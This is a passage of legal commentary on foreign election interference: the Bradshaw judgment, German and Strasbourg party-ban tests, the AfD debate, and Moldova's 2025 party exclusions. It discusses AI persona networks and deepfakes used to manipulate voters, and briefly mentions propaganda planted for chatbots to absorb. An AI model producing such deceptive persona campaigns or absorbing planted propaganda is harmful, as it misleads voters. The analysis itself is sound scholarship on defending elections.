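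The Court also warned that measures against disinformation can violate freedom of expression under Article 10. A state must design them carefully, especially before an election, when information of all kinds should circulate freely. The judges told states to consider the risk of a government using such measures to interfere in its own elections, and recalled their judgments against Russia's "foreign agent" laws. They found that states broadly agree that foreign interference is dangerous but not on what to do about it, so they gave states a wide margin of appreciation.

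### Why the United Kingdom's response was enough

The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged shortcomings in the government's initial response but found that two parliamentary inquiries had since provided "two thorough and independent investigations". This is the weakest part of the judgment. Both committees had complained that the government was not investigating, yet the Court counted their own inquiries as the investigations. Both inquiries also concentrated on the 2016 referendum and finished before the 2019 general election, so neither examined the only legislative election in the MPs' case, and therefore the only vote that the right protects. The government had mentioned a criminal investigation connected with 2019, but the Court received no details of its progress or outcome.

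On one point, the judges reasonably answered that the public inquiry the MPs had sought in the English courts would have lacked the investigative powers of the police and intelligence agencies. The MPs also did not tell the Strasbourg Court what else the government should have done.

The Court relied more heavily on three new statutes. All of them became law after the MPs had applied to Strasbourg, so a state can apparently correct an omission while the case against it is pending. The Court said that these and other measures appeared to address the gaps the MPs had listed in the English proceedings, but it did not go through the list, and the measures address some gaps better than others.

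| What the MPs said was missing | What the United Kingdom had done by the time of the judgment | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A body legally responsible for preventing foreign interference | Set up a counter-disinformation unit (2019) and the Defending Democracy Taskforce (2022) | Partly: both mainly coordinate the work of others |
| A duty to show the source, sponsor and country of origin of online political advertisements | Elections Act 2022: digital campaign material must carry the name and address of its promoter or of the person it is published for | Closely |
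| A duty on social media companies to cooperate with the security agencies | Online Safety Act 2023: companies must act against illegal content, with foreign interference among the priority offences | Partly: the duty concerns content |
| A ban on foreign donations | Elections Act 2022: only UK-based groups and eligible overseas voters may spend as outside campaigners. Older law already barred donations from ineligible foreign sources | Partly |
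| A register of people acting for foreign powers | National Security Act 2023: Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Closely |

The National Security Act 2023 also created an offence of foreign interference, made it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in harmful activity, and raised the maximum sentences for some election offences committed on behalf of a foreign power. The Court concluded that any remaining failings were not serious enough to impair the essence of the MPs' rights.

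The Court did not test the new offences against Article 10. De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, argues that the judges implicitly treated them as proportionate by listing them with approval. That may go too far, because the MPs had made no complaint about freedom of expression and nobody prosecuted under the Act was before the Court. A person convicted of foreign interference could still argue that the offence is too broad. But a government that wants to copy the offence can now cite a Strasbourg judgment that mentions it favourably, and may leave out whatever safeguards Britain attaches to it.

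The registration scheme raises a similar problem. The Court condemned Russia's register of foreign agents and, eight paragraphs later, counted a British register in the government's favour. The British scheme covers political influence directed by a foreign power, while Russia attached a stigmatising label to critics and independent media under rules the Court had found arbitrary. But the judges did not draw this distinction, which governments drafting such laws need.

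The evidence in *Bradshaw* described state broadcasters, trolls, bots and leaked documents, but none of it concerned generative AI. The duty to keep protective measures under review matters most for newer methods. For example, a rule that online campaign material must name its promoter works when the promoter is willing to be named, but the operator of an AI swarm will not be willing.

### Judge Jakab's proposals

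András Jakab, the judge elected for Austria, agreed with the result but thought the Court should have said much more. In a concurring opinion, he sorted responses to foreign interference into measures the Convention forbids, those it permits if they are proportionate, and those it requires. Foreign-agent laws belong in the first group. For the second, he cited a 2007 judgment that upheld France's refusal to let a Basque party take money from its sister party in Spain. He complained that the Court had identified almost no measures in the third group. He suggested that some of the British measures might be obligations and not just good practice, but he did not say which.

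He also proposed that defensive measures could be stronger the less democratic the country behind the interference, as judged by its membership of the Council of Europe, its record of carrying out the Court's judgments, or published democracy indices. This fits the idea of militant democracy, but it assumes that the source of the interference is known. In Romania, the evidence pointed in several directions. A sliding scale would have given the government a reason to stress the Russian link because it would have justified the strongest response, even though it was the least well documented part of the case.

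Jakab's practical suggestions are mostly about the design of social media. He worried less about individual falsehoods than about "noise", so much manipulated material that people can no longer receive information in any useful sense. He proposed that platforms show whether an account belongs to a verified person, someone using a pseudonym, an organisation, a fact-checked media company or a bot, and let users filter out any of these groups. By default, feeds would contain only accounts the user follows. Platforms would delay new posts, perhaps by a few hours, to slow the spread of viral material. He also recommended considering a ban on micro-targeted political advertising, which shows different messages to narrowly chosen groups. He wanted rules for paid influencers, guaranteed access to platform data for researchers, and a requirement that chatbot companies guard against propaganda planted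 for their models to absorb.

Account labels are promising because they address a swarm's main deception, the apparent number of independent speakers, without requiring anyone to judge whether a post is true. But a swarm's personas could register as pseudonymous users, and people who filtered out pseudonyms would also stop seeing posts from dissidents and whistleblowers, whom Jakab wanted to protect. Giving researchers access to data poses much less risk to free expression and would have helped in Romania, where estimates of the number of coordinated accounts varied widely.

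The waiting period is the hardest to defend. It would apply to everyone except privileged accounts, such as those of fact-checked media companies, so someone would have to decide which media qualify. On the last day of a campaign, it would delay a candidate's reply to a false story as much as the story itself. It also comes close to the prior restraints on speech that the Court has repeatedly warned against.

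Jakab conceded that none of these measures follows directly from the Convention. In his view, states need only weigh such options in a transparent process and update their rules regularly. The Court could enforce this duty without designing social networks itself. It would have been a sensible minimum for the whole chamber to adopt.

### Too weak or too open to abuse

Before the judgment, Pentney and Shattock (2025) argued in *Disinformation and Democracy on the Docket* that the Court's case law protected individual candidates and neglected the electorate. In a 2007 case, for example, the Court reviewed Russia's disqualification of two candidates for giving false information about their jobs. It upheld one disqualification because the candidate had knowingly claimed a post he no longer held, and rejected the other because that candidate had not acted in bad faith. The Court considered voters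 only as people whom a candidate might mislead. Pentney and Shattock wanted the Court to recognise a right of the public as a whole, to require prevention as well as investigation after the event, and to explain how free elections and free expression fit together.

The Court partly addressed the first two. It confirmed that the right to free elections covers the circulation of political information before a vote, and that states may have to prevent harm. On the third, it mainly gave a warning, although Pentney and Shattock had pointed to cases that suggest a workable rule. In 2013 the Court upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, largely because campaigners could still use other media. In 2008 it had rejected a Norwegian ban on televised political advertising that left a small pensioners' party with little access to viewers. A measure that closes one channel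 is therefore easier to justify when speakers have a realistic alternative.

Pentney (2026), in *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, calls the judgment an important milestone but criticises the uncertainty it leaves about what states must do. She also argues that claimants face a potentially insurmountable burden of proof while states can comply fairly easily. The facts of the case support her, since the MPs had two parliamentary reports and an admission from the government. Citizens of a country whose parliament never held an inquiry would have far less evidence, so the states that investigate least may be the hardest to sue. The rule against flagrant failures is meant to catch such states, but a claimant still needs credible allegations.

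The MPs asked the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, to rehear the case. According to *Foreign Interference and the Future of Free Elections* (2025), an article by their solicitors, Leigh Day, they argued that the Court should have recognised a separate duty to investigate, had not made clear what protective measures states must take, and had allowed states too wide a margin of appreciation. The Grand Chamber refused the request in December 2025, which made the judgment final.

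The harshest criticism comes from Cristo (2025), a whistleblower on Russian activity in British politics, in *Why Did the ECHR Deny Us the Right to Know*. He argues that the ruling protects European governments that real investigations would embarrass, and he questions the judges' impartiality because six of the seven came from countries where, in his view, Russian interference had succeeded. A judge's nationality is poor evidence of bias, and Jakab, one of the six, wrote the opinion with the strictest demands on governments. Cristo is more convincing when he argues that a separate duty to investigate would have let campaigners across Europe take reluctant governments to court.

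Other critics worry about how governments will use the new duty. The British government argued that a state should not have to referee public debate, and that investigating interference that had broken no electoral law could appear to favour one party. *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms* (John-Hopkins, 2026) is sympathetic to Jakab's approach but warns that politicians may use real, exaggerated or invented claims of interference to discredit opponents and justify excluding them. In Panopticon's *Russian bots and the expansion of human rights law*, Hannah Slarks, one of the government's barristers, expects claimants in other fields to rely on the Court's willingness to expand human rights duties as technology changes.

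Both groups of critics object to the Court leaving the duty undefined. A passive government can claim that it has done enough, and an aggressive one can claim that the Court required it to act. OPORA discusses *Bradshaw* alongside proposals for Ukraine's first post-war elections that include blocking disinformation, making candidates declare that they have no ties to Russia, and keeping some people off the ballot. Ukraine may have good reasons for such measures after Russia's invasion, but *Bradshaw* does not require them.

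Overreach seems the greater of the two dangers because the Court is so slow to check it. *Bradshaw* took more than three years from application to judgment. A candidate or news site silenced before an election might not win in Strasbourg until long after the votes were counted.

### How the judgment has been used, and what it leaves open

The official guide to the Court's case law on free elections now has a subsection on foreign interference, which rested on *Bradshaw* alone when De Naeyer described it in January 2026. Two months later, the Venice Commission cited the judgment in its *Report on Freedom of Expression, Prohibition of Hate Speech* (2026), which deals with election campaigns. The Commission wrote that a state might have to adopt protective measures where there is credible evidence of interference by a hostile state. The Court had set a higher threshold, requiring a real risk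 to the essence of the right to free elections. If national authorities rely on the Commission's wording, the duty will apply to almost every election in Europe.

The Court never decided whether the three MPs were victims of a violation, which every applicant must show. In principle, any eligible voter or candidate could be a victim, but they need convincing evidence that interference was likely to impair the essence of the right. The judges accepted that the Russian activity was intense enough to be capable of this, but reasoned that victim status also depended on how well the state had protected its voters. Once they found that protection adequate, they left the question open. De Naeyer infers that politicians may be able to bring claims on behalf of the electorate. Jakab would have made it easier for everyone to bring claims, by analogy with secret surveillance, where people may complain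 without proving they were watched.

The duty still largely excludes presidential elections and referendums. The Court used reports about the 2016 referendum only as evidence that Russia threatened British democracy in general, and did not extend the right beyond legislative elections. On that reading, Romania had no duty under this article to protect its 2024 presidential election from the TikTok campaign, but it did have to protect the parliamentary election held a week after the first presidential round.

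The judgment also barely addresses domestic manipulation. The duty it describes arises when a hostile state interferes, but a domestic party or a wealthy individual could run the same network of false personas. The older case on Russian television suggests that states have some duty to correct unfair conditions within their own borders. But politicians routinely exaggerate and leave things out, and De Naeyer expects the Court's next difficult cases to concern the line between that and deceiving the electorate. If the government is responsible for the deception, a wide margin of appreciation lets it choose the remedy.

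## Banning a party: the German and Strasbourg tests

In *Bradshaw*, the Strasbourg Court let states take precautions against foreign interference before a threat is imminent. It demands more of a state that dissolves a party, because dissolution takes a choice away from voters at the next election and every later one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court last revised its own test in 2017. Both courts consider what the party wants, how close it is to getting it, and whose words and acts count against it. Deciding whose conduct counts becomes difficult when many of a party's most active supporters are accounts that someone else runs.

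### The German procedure

Three bodies may apply to have a party banned: the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) and the federal government. Only the Constitutional Court can grant the application, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains. Six of the eight judges on the panel must rule against the party. If they do, the Court dissolves it, forbids anyone to found a substitute, and can confiscate its assets. The party's members of the Bundestag lose their seats.

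Those who apply for a ban are mostly the accused party's competitors, so letting only judges decide protects the party from a majority that would like fewer rivals. It doesn't ensure that anyone seeks a ban when one is justified, because nobody has to apply and politicians may hold back for fear of losing the case.

*12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, a university paper, lists five applications to ban a party since 1951. The Court granted two, banning the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), a successor to the Nazi party, in 1952 and the Communist Party (KPD) in 1956. An application in 1993 failed because the judges found that its target, a small neo-Nazi group, did not qualify as a party. The interior minister could therefore ban it as an association. The other two concerned the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964.

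The Communist ruling set a low threshold for banning a party. The KPD had won only 2.2 percent of the vote in 1953, and the judges held that they could ban a party even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

### The NPD and the possibility of success

The first application to ban the NPD, made in 2001, failed mainly because intelligence informants held senior positions in the party, according to Theil (2017) in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*. If the state's agents help to run a party, judges cannot tell which of its statements are its own. When the Bundesrat tried again in 2013, it had to show that the intelligence agencies had withdrawn their informants from the leadership.

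The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) settled that second application and is now the main authority on party bans. A party can be banned only if it opposes something indispensable to a free constitutional state, namely human dignity, democracy or the rule of law. This must be clear from its aims or its adherents' behaviour, and judges may look behind a moderate programme to find its real aims. Holding the wrong opinions is not enough. The party must also work systematically towards its aims, though its methods need not be illegal. Finally, there must be "specific and weighty indications" that it could succeed, a requirement the judges call potentiality.

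The NPD met every condition except potentiality. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, in which everyone else would lose most of their rights, and it worked towards this systematically. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election, and held no seats in any federal or state parliament. No other party in those parliaments would work with it. The Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), describes success by democratic means as "entirely impossible". The judges unanimously refused the ban and expressly abandoned the rule from the Communist case.

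The potentiality requirement protects harmless fringe parties, but it leaves the state little time to act. A party may be too weak to ban until it is so strong that a ban would deprive millions of people of their chosen party. The judges tried to give the state more time by requiring only that the party's success be possible, not probable. They reasoned that the constitution's framers had seen the Nazis rise and wanted the state to step in early.

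They also refused to add a separate proportionality test. Once a party meets the conditions, the Court must declare it unconstitutional, however much that harms its voters.

### Cutting off the money instead

Parliament responded to the NPD ruling within months by adding the funding sanction in Article 21(3). All three eligible bodies applied in 2019 to use it against the NPD. On 23 January 2024 the Court excluded the party, by then renamed Die Heimat ("the homeland"), from state funding for six years. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* reports that the judgment was the first of its kind.

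The conditions for excluding a party from state funding largely match those for a ban, except that the party's chances of success are irrelevant. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) describes a party with 3,199 members and 0.1 percent of the vote in 2021. The party had already lost its entitlement to public money because of that result, so the ruling saved taxpayers nothing immediately. The judges treated its recruitment on social media as especially strong evidence that it was working towards its aims and not merely professing them. They did not need to consider accounts run by outsiders.

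### What the Strasbourg Court requires

Refah Partisi, an Islamist party, came first in Turkey's 1995 parliamentary election and led a coalition government. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 because of its leaders' speeches and acts against secularism. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003) and set the test it still uses. There must be plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy. The acts and speeches must be attributable to the party as a whole. Taken together, they must clearly show that the party advocates a form of society incompatible with democracy. The ban must also be proportionate.

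Refah's leaders had called for separate legal systems for different religious communities, favoured sharia, and left open the use of force. The party had been in government, so the risk was real. It expelled some of its most extreme speakers only after the case against it had begun, which did not persuade the judges that it had rejected those speakers' views. The ruling was more contested at first than it looks now. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* records that three of the seven judges who first heard the case in 2001 thought the ban disproportionate. All 17 judges of the Grand Chamber then upheld the ban.

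*United Communist Party of Turkey v. Turkey* (1998) concerned a party that Turkey moved to ban within days of its foundation in June 1990. The national court objected to the word "communist" in the party's name and to a programme that recognised a distinct Kurdish people. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of freedom of association because the name did not prove dangerous aims, the programme called for a democratic solution to the Kurdish conflict, and the party had hardly had time to do anything. A summary in the legal database Lexploria describes parties as "essential to proper functioning of democracy", which is why the Court reads the grounds for banning them narrowly.

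In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), by contrast, the Strasbourg court upheld a ban. Spain's Supreme Court had dissolved the two Basque separatist parties in 2003 because of their links to the armed group ETA. The Strasbourg judges relied partly on the parties' refusal to condemn ETA's attacks, reasoning that a politician's silence can, in certain circumstances, express a position as clearly as a speech.

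Isolated remarks are not enough to justify a ban, however. In two Turkish cases, decided in 2002 and 2016, individual members had endorsed violence on a few occasions, and the Court found that banning the whole party was disproportionate.

Some scholars doubt that Germany's test meets the Strasbourg court's standard, because it requires only that a party's success be possible, which is a weaker condition than a sufficiently imminent risk. In the NPD judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court replied that Strasbourg had approved the Spanish ban without considering how large or powerful the Basque parties were. That reply is fair for parties that support terrorism, but less convincing for a party that uses only words and votes, because the size of the risk then depends on the party's prospects of gaining power.

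### The dispute over the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, won 20.8 percent of the vote and more than ten million votes at the 2025 federal election. On 6 September 2026 it won 43.8 percent in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt. According to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026), the state parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier on 8 December with 44 votes, two more than he needed. The party has 39 of the 83 seats, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him in the secret ballot. He is the first far-right politician to lead a German state government since the Second World War.

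The reasons that saved the NPD from a ban therefore don't apply to the AfD, which wins elections, runs a state, and can find votes outside its own ranks. A ban would depend on whether its real aims are unconstitutional and whether the most extreme statements by its politicians count as the party's own.

On 2 May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service reclassified the AfD from a "suspected case" to a confirmed right-wing extremist endeavour. It argued that the party's prevailing idea of the German people is based on ancestry and leads it to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims, in breach of their human dignity. The AfD sued three days later. In February 2026 Cologne's administrative court largely granted the party's request for interim relief (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung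 einstufen*, 2026). Until the court decides the main case, the service may neither apply the new classification nor publicise it.

dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026) reports that the main hearing will start on 10 March 2027. In the meantime the party has done worse against some state agencies. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (2026) describes how a higher court rejected an urgent appeal by its Lower Saxony branch against a similar upgrade. The Saxony-Anhalt branch is also classified as extremist.

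The ban procedure does not require an intelligence classification. But much of the same evidence would go before the Constitutional Court, so a defeat in Cologne would be a bad sign for a ban application.

By early December 2026 no eligible body had applied for a ban, although several politicians were working towards an application. In August, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, called for proceedings (dpa-AFX, *Özdemir und Pistorius*, 2026). Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig wants a systematic examination first (Gaugele, *AfD-Regierungschef?*, 2026), and ten states sought a similar examination after Siegmund's election (*Nach Siegmund-Wahl*). In October, the sociologist Gerald Knaus said that supporters were three votes short in the Bundesrat (Deutschlandfunk, *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). The AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel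 expects an application in 2027 (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag*, 2026).

Supporters of banning the AfD say that the legal conditions are met and that waiting is dangerous. In an open letter, at least 1,051 lawyers accuse the party of violating the constitutional principles of human dignity and democracy (ntv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). A legal opinion by the civil rights group GFF, dated 25 June, also concludes that the AfD is unconstitutional (Nichau, *unerwartet*, 2026). Supporters can also cite the judges in the NPD case, who thought the state should act before an anti-democratic party becomes likely to win.

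Opponents reply that a ban would silence a large part of the electorate, and that a failed application would let the AfD claim that the country's highest court had cleared it. The party presents the effort as panic among rivals who are losing elections. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Siegmund's election a watershed but said that it was democratically and legally sound and that the country's institutions were resilient. In a May 2026 INSA poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* (2026), 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban, 38 percent supported one, and 15 percent were undecided.

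Judges should ignore the poll, but politicians deciding whether to apply have reason to consider it, since a ban that most people reject could damage trust in the Court. The open letter and the GFF opinion show that many lawyers think the case is strong, but not how well the evidence would withstand a challenge from the AfD's lawyers. The interim ruling in Cologne is a reason for caution. A thorough examination before any application therefore makes sense, although it gives the AfD something to campaign against.

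### A party with 50,000 uninvited supporters

Suppose a lawful German party wants tighter immigration rules. It has 3,000 members and about 1 percent of the vote. A network based abroad runs 50,000 AI personas that praise the party, argue with its critics and recommend it to voters. Many of the personas also demand that naturalised Germans lose their citizenship, which the party has never proposed. The party did not ask for this help and does not know about it.

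The Federal Constitutional Court defines a party's "adherents" as all persons who support its cause and profess their commitment to it, whether or not they are members. Personas are not persons, so someone who operates 50,000 of them does not give the party 50,000 adherents. The human operator might qualify as one, but only if he really supports the party, and he may be a contractor who also promotes its opponents.

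Calling the operator an adherent would change little. The judges attribute a non-member's behaviour to a party only if the party influenced or approved it in some way. They also rejected the argument that a party answers for crimes merely because it helped to create the political climate in which people committed them. On these facts, a court could infer nothing about the party's aims from the demands about citizenship. The result is the same under Strasbourg's test, which also requires acts attributable to the party.

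The answer changes with the party's own conduct.

| What the party did | Would judges attribute the network's conduct to it? |
|---|---|
| Knew nothing | No |
| Found out and said nothing | Probably not, unless its silence clearly meant approval |
| Had its leaders endorse the demands about citizenship | Yes, for the demands they endorsed |
| Had its executive pay the network or supply its messages | Yes, for what it commissioned or directed |
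| Ran the personas from its own headquarters | Yes |

The hardest case is a party that stays silent about a network of personas praising it. A German party can be responsible for an ordinary member's political statements if it knew of them and condoned them when it could have disciplined the member. A party cannot expel a persona, but it could disown the network and report the accounts, and refusing to do either might look like approval. The Basque case partly supports this view, but the parties there stayed silent about killings by a group they had close links to. If silence about flattering posts were enough to make a party responsible, any hostile network could force a party to choose between constant denials and legal danger.

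Payment and coordination are simpler in law but harder to prove. The conduct of a party's executive counts as the party's own, so a bank transfer from its treasurer would be sufficient proof. A transfer from a volunteer's private account would not, unless the leadership knew of it and condoned it. Judges would probably face evidence like that in the Romanian case, where the alleged financier first approached the campaign through a volunteer. If the network's sponsor instead paid the party, the party may have broken the rules on foreign donations, but that alone would not make its aims unconstitutional.

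Even a party that runs all 50,000 personas itself would not necessarily qualify for a ban. Judges could attribute the deception to the party, but they would still have to find that it was fighting the constitutional order. Arguably it was, because the Court counts the equal participation of all citizens in forming the political will as part of democracy, and a party that invents 50,000 citizens gives itself a larger share of influence. But a party that hides illegal donations also gains unfair influence, and Germany normally punishes that with financial penalties and prosecutions. If the party uses the personas to argue for lower taxes, a ban would be far out of proportion to the offence.

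The judges in the NPD case did, however, accept that a party may meet the test by creating an "atmosphere of fear", even in a limited area and without committing crimes, if this is objectively likely to stop people taking part in politics freely. A party that used its personas to threaten local candidates until they withdrew could come within that rule. Judges would need evidence of why the candidates withdrew, since the volume of abuse alone would not show that it had worked.

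Investigators could also spoil the case, because German judges will not accept a ban application based essentially on material that informants played a crucial part in writing. If undercover officers had joined the network and written some of its most extreme posts, the state would have to separate these from everyone else's.

### Can amplification make a small party dangerous?

Suppose instead that the party already has unconstitutional aims, as the NPD did, and escapes a ban only because it is weak. The network's posts are then irrelevant as evidence of the party's aims, but they might make the party's success possible.

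To assess potentiality, German judges consider a party's membership, organisation, finances, campaigning ability, election results, allies and public offices, along with any other relevant facts. They refer to the party's own means of influence and whether it uses them, which suggests that a network of personas it did not invite should not count. But they also consider election results without asking how the party won its votes. If the personas' support won the party seats in parliament, the party would still be dangerous.

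The NPD won about 560,000 votes in 2013 and would have needed about 1.6 million more to reach the 5 percent that normally secures seats in the Bundestag. At the 1 percent rate that Velez and colleagues estimated for hidden persuasion on basic income, a network would have to reach 160 million people, more than twice the German electorate, to gain those votes. At the 21 percent rate of their open conversation, it would need about 7.6 million conversations, or roughly 150 for each persona.

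The software could easily manage 150 conversations each. It would be harder to find millions of voters willing to have a long political argument with a stranger. Many Germans also have firmer views on a neo-Nazi party than Americans have on basic income, so the true number would probably be much higher. Winning 5 percent of the vote would give the party seats but would not bring it close to abolishing democracy.

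Judges should therefore weigh the voters, members, money and allies that a party actually has, and disregard followers and engagement that may be synthetic. If they treated online popularity as evidence of potentiality, staged interference could get a fringe party banned as well as an election annulled.

Judges need not wait for an election to show the danger, because potentiality requires only a possibility. Before polling day, they may use membership figures, donations and well-conducted polls. These are harder to fake than follower counts, although personas can also fill in online surveys, so polls of people recruited offline would be better evidence.

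### What a ban would do to the network

If the party were banned, its 3,000 members would lose their organisation and its property, and could not found a replacement. Its voters, including those who had never seen a post from the network, would lose their preferred choice. Any members of parliament it had would normally lose their seats, which may itself raise a problem in Strasbourg. In 2002 the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to free elections by automatically unseating all of a dissolved party's members of parliament. In the Refah case, by contrast, only five of the party's 157 members of parliament lost their seats, and the Court took that into account when it found the ban proportionate.

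Banning the party would do little to disrupt the network if the party had no part in it, because a German judgment does not shut down servers abroad. The operator could give the personas new opinions the same day, assign them to another party, or have them campaign against the ban, which would be useful to an operator who wants Germans to distrust their courts. The prohibition on substitute organisations would apply to the party's former members but not to the software.

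A ban would do more if the party had paid for the network, since dissolving the party and confiscating its assets would remove the network's customer. But the state would then have a payment trail and named suspects, so prosecutors and party-finance officials could act without a ban. Removing the network's accounts would also disrupt the operation directly, without affecting the party's honest supporters.

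Party cases are also too slow to stop an operation before a vote. The Communist case took almost five years, the second NPD case more than three, and the Die Heimat case more than four. Governments that want a faster remedy may be tempted to keep parties off the ballot, as Moldova did before its 2025 election. Georgia's ruling party has gone further and asked its constitutional court to ban the main opposition parties.

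## Moldova's exclusion of parties before the 2025 election

On 26 September 2025, two days before a parliamentary election, Moldova's Central Electoral Commission removed the candidates of one party, Heart of Moldova, and cancelled the registration of another, Moldova Mare ("Greater Moldova"). The authorities had already banned another party, suspended broadcasters, blocked websites and rewritten the law on parties. They had strong evidence that a network funded from abroad was buying votes. But Moldova had lost a case at the European Court of Human Rights for striking a party from the ballot just before the 2014 election.

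### Vote-buying and paid posts

Moldova borders Ukraine and has been a candidate for EU membership since 2022. In October 2024 Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on writing EU membership into the constitution. The referendum passed by fewer than 11,000 votes, and President Maia Sandu, who supports membership, won the run-off on 3 November.

The authorities say that Russia interfered in the 2024 votes and again in 2025, with help from supporters of Ilan Șor, a fugitive businessman sentenced in his absence to 15 years for fraud and money laundering. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), the final report of the main international observers, gives the official figures. The police chief said that vote-buying schemes had involved more than 138,000 accounts and transactions since the 2024 votes. This figure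 does not count voters, so it cannot be compared with the referendum's margin. Organisers used cryptocurrency and cards linked to a Russian bank, Promsvyazbank, and directed voters through dozens of Telegram groups. Between July and October 2025 investigators carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people.

Journalists and researchers supplied separate evidence. Investigations by the BBC, Bloomberg and others, which ODIHR considers credible, found a foreign-funded network that organised vote-buying and disinformation. The network offered an undercover BBC reporter money to post propaganda. The BBC linked it to at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views, and some of the accounts posed as news outlets. Civil society groups reported over 12,500 suspect posts, accounts and networks to the platforms, which acted on fewer than half. TikTok said it had removed more than 100,000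 fake accounts.

ODIHR's monitors found networks of new accounts that appeared to coordinate and often used unlabelled deepfakes, including one with a promise that gas prices would halve. Moldova's cybersecurity agency also had a copy of the electoral commission's website taken down. The operation used some AI-generated content but depended heavily on paying people, much like the TikTok campaign in Romania.

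On 28 November 2024 Moldova's Constitutional Court confirmed Sandu's victory despite what it called an unprecedented scale of voter corruption. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Law No. 100/2025 containing a set of legislative amendments* (2026) explains that the judges did not think the proven cases justified annulment. Romania's judges annulled their own country's election eight days later. The Moldovan judges had an easier decision because the network's side had lost, and a new vote would have given it a second chance. They also found that the law met only the minimum required by the state's duty to fight electoral corruption.

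### The Șor party and its successors

The Constitutional Court banned the Șor party in June 2023. Moldova's constitution prohibits parties that fight against political pluralism, the rule of law, or the country's sovereignty, independence or territorial integrity. Five of the party's members of parliament kept their seats as independents, whereas under German law they would have lost their seats when the party was banned.

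After the Constitutional Court banned the party, parliament tried to stop its former members from standing for election. The Court struck down the first version of the rule in 2023 because it ignored individual circumstances and gave those affected no effective remedy. Parliament passed a narrower version that October, and the Court struck it down in March 2024 as disproportionate.

Law 100/2025, adopted on 13 June 2025 with the votes of the governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), targeted organisations instead. It lets the Chișinău Court of Appeal dissolve a party that continues a banned one, and suspend it while the case is pending. A suspended party cannot contest elections, hold rallies or produce political advertising, according to *HEART OF MOLDOVA Party not to be able to participate*, a report by the state news agency Moldpres. To identify a successor, judges consider shared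 leaders, ideology, money and media, and "any other relevant circumstances".

In its *Amicus curiae brief on the status of, and the measures concerning, successor parties* (2026), the Venice Commission found these criteria objective but warned that they could become arbitrary if a single link were enough. It also accepted that suspension and dissolution can in principle be justified. The Constitutional Court had asked for the brief 16 days before the election and received it more than five months afterwards.

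The authorities first used the new power against the four parties that formed the Victory Bloc. In early August the electoral commission had already dropped three of them from the list of eligible parties over unregistered changes to their records (Radio Moldova, 2025). On 19 August the Court of Appeal suspended all four without warning as alleged successors to the Șor party. They lost their appeal, but voters at least had almost six weeks before the election to choose another party.

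### The removals of 26 September

Heart of Moldova, led by Irina Vlah, belonged to the Patriotic Bloc, which Newsday described as one of the main opponents of PAS. In mid-September the electoral commission asked the Ministry of Justice to act against the party. According to Moldpres' *Moldovan Central Electoral Commission cancels registration of Heart of Moldova party members*, the commission had found illegal financing. ODIHR, however, reported that the commission could not conclusively confirm serious violations but had reasonable suspicions.

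On 19 September the ministry asked the Court of Appeal to restrict the party for 12 months and to suspend it while the request was pending. The allegations included voter bribery and money laundering, according to *Moldova bars pro-Russia party from parliamentary elections* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). The court ordered the suspension on 25 September, the commission removed the candidates the next day, and the Supreme Court rejected an appeal on 27 September. The Patriotic Bloc stayed on the ballot but had to drop 30 candidates, 26 from Heart of Moldova and four to meet the gender quota.

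Moldova Mare had joined the ballot only on 5 September, when the Supreme Court overturned an earlier refusal. A rival, the European Social Democratic Party, then accused it of taking foreign money and working with Șor. Police and intelligence agencies sent the electoral commission further allegations, including one of voter bribery. The commission cancelled the party's registration by six votes, with three abstentions, as Moldpres' *Elections 2025 // Greater Moldova Party excluded from electoral race* (2025) records.

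Both courts rejected Moldova Mare's appeal on polling day, the Supreme Court only a few hours before voting ended, so people who voted for the party that morning did not know whether their votes would count. According to Moldpres' *Votes cast for Greater Moldova Party declared invalid*, the commission told officials to treat ballots marked for the party as invalid.

### Comparison with the Patria case

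*Political Party "Patria" and Others v. the Republic of Moldova* (2020) arose from a letter in which the police chief told the electoral commission, four days before the November 2014 election, that the Patria party had used foreign money. Patria had almost 9 percent in a poll that month. Its leading candidate, the businessman Renato Usatîi, had declared 14.9 million lei in cash when he entered Moldova and had spent 6.7 million in two transactions. The police concluded that the remaining 8.2 million, about €440,000, had paid for the campaign.

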